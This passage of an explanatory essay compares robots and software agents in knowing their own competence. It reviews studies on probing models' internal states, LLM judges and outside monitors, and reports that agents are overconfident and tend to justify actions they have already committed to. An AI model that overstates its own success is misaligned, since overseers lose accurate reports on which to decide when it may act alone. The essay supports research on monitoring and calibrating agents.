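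In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) found that models contain more information about their success than their outputs reveal. They trained simple statistical programs to predict success from the internal activity of three coding models on three kinds of task. In all nine combinations, these programs separated successes from failures better than the probabilities the models gave to their own words, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.84 compared with 0.45 to 0.70. The models were small and fairly old, but the result fits similar evidence from SAFE.

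### What software agents can borrow from robots

A robot can check its self-model many times a second, because its sensors measure where its arm went soon after each command. A software agent often gets no such signal, because a program can run without an error message and still do the wrong thing. A user may not notice the failure for weeks, and the agent can't learn to predict failures that nobody records.

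This difference has exceptions. A robot's sensors can show that it dropped a cup, but not that it put the cup in the wrong cupboard. A coding agent that runs a good set of tests gets clear feedback within seconds. Feedback about movement is easier to get than feedback about whether the result is what somebody wanted, which both robots and coding agents have trouble getting.

A robot's body is also fairly stable, so a few examples can be enough to correct its self-model after damage. A software agent has no comparable body, and its abilities can change when engineers give it a new tool, rewrite its instructions or retrain it. KnowBody tripled the robot's success rate by changing only the software around the model. A competence estimate therefore has to describe the whole system, not just the language model inside it.

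Software agents could adopt two practices from KnowBody. They could record which version of the model, tools and instructions produced each result, and recheck any estimate that depended on a part that has changed. They could also answer "unknown" when they have no relevant results, instead of giving a number that looks precise. After a major change, it seems sensible for an agent to practise on tasks where mistakes do no harm before relying on its old record, just as a repaired robot should first make slow test movements.

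### Would an outside monitor judge better?

If agents are so overconfident, perhaps an outside monitor should judge their competence. A monitor can keep records from thousands of agents, and it has no earlier decision of its own to justify. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that agents are overconfident partly because they tend to justify actions they have already committed to. Lin and colleagues add that an agent cannot learn how reliable an outside tool is by introspection.

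But an outside monitor isn't necessarily better. Suvarna and colleagues gave three models the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task and asked them to pick one that had succeeded. Picking at random would find a successful attempt 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would find one 85% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B itself reached 54%, Tmax-9B (a model of the same size trained from it) reached 55%, and the much larger GLM-5.2 reached 65%. GLM-5.2 was also the best judge of its own attempts. This suggests the judge's ability matters more than whether it is an outsider, so a weak monitor could be worse than the agent it monitors.

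Several outside judges can also all be too optimistic. Before the software repairs began, Kaddour's three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. As with a robot's candidate self-models, agreement is weak evidence if all the judges make the same mistake.

The judge's instructions also affect its confidence. When Kaddour and colleagues asked judges to look for bugs instead of just checking whether a repair was correct, average confidence fell from 73% to 61% for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 61% to 47% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT's confidence fell about equally for good and bad repairs, so a simple correction would have worked as well. Claude's and Gemini's confidence fell more for bad repairs, though the sample was too small to be sure.

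The best monitor may be an outside program with access to the agent's internal state, like SAFE and the programs by Mammen and colleagues. Such a program can also check the agent's stated intentions. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had to state a short-term intention with every robot action. It completed 42 of 76 tasks, the same number as without this requirement, so the monitor could get this extra information with almost no loss in performance.

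A monitor also has to check whether the robot can stop safely, because a humanoid that stops to ask for help may fall over. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens used simulations to build PRISM, which warns a human operator when a humanoid may be unable to return safely to a neutral standing position, for example because the floor is slippery or the robot is holding something. According to Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (2026), the robot could eventually use PRISM itself to avoid such situations.

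An agent's own estimate can still be useful alongside a monitor's, as long as the agent relies on the lower of the two. If either one puts the chance of success at 70%, the agent should ask for help, even if the other puts it at 95%. Kaddour and colleagues tested a similar rule by taking the lower of the estimates made before and after each repair. Compared with using the later estimate alone, this reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.5. The lower estimates were still far too high for both models, so they would need correcting against real results before anyone used them to decide when an agent may act alone.
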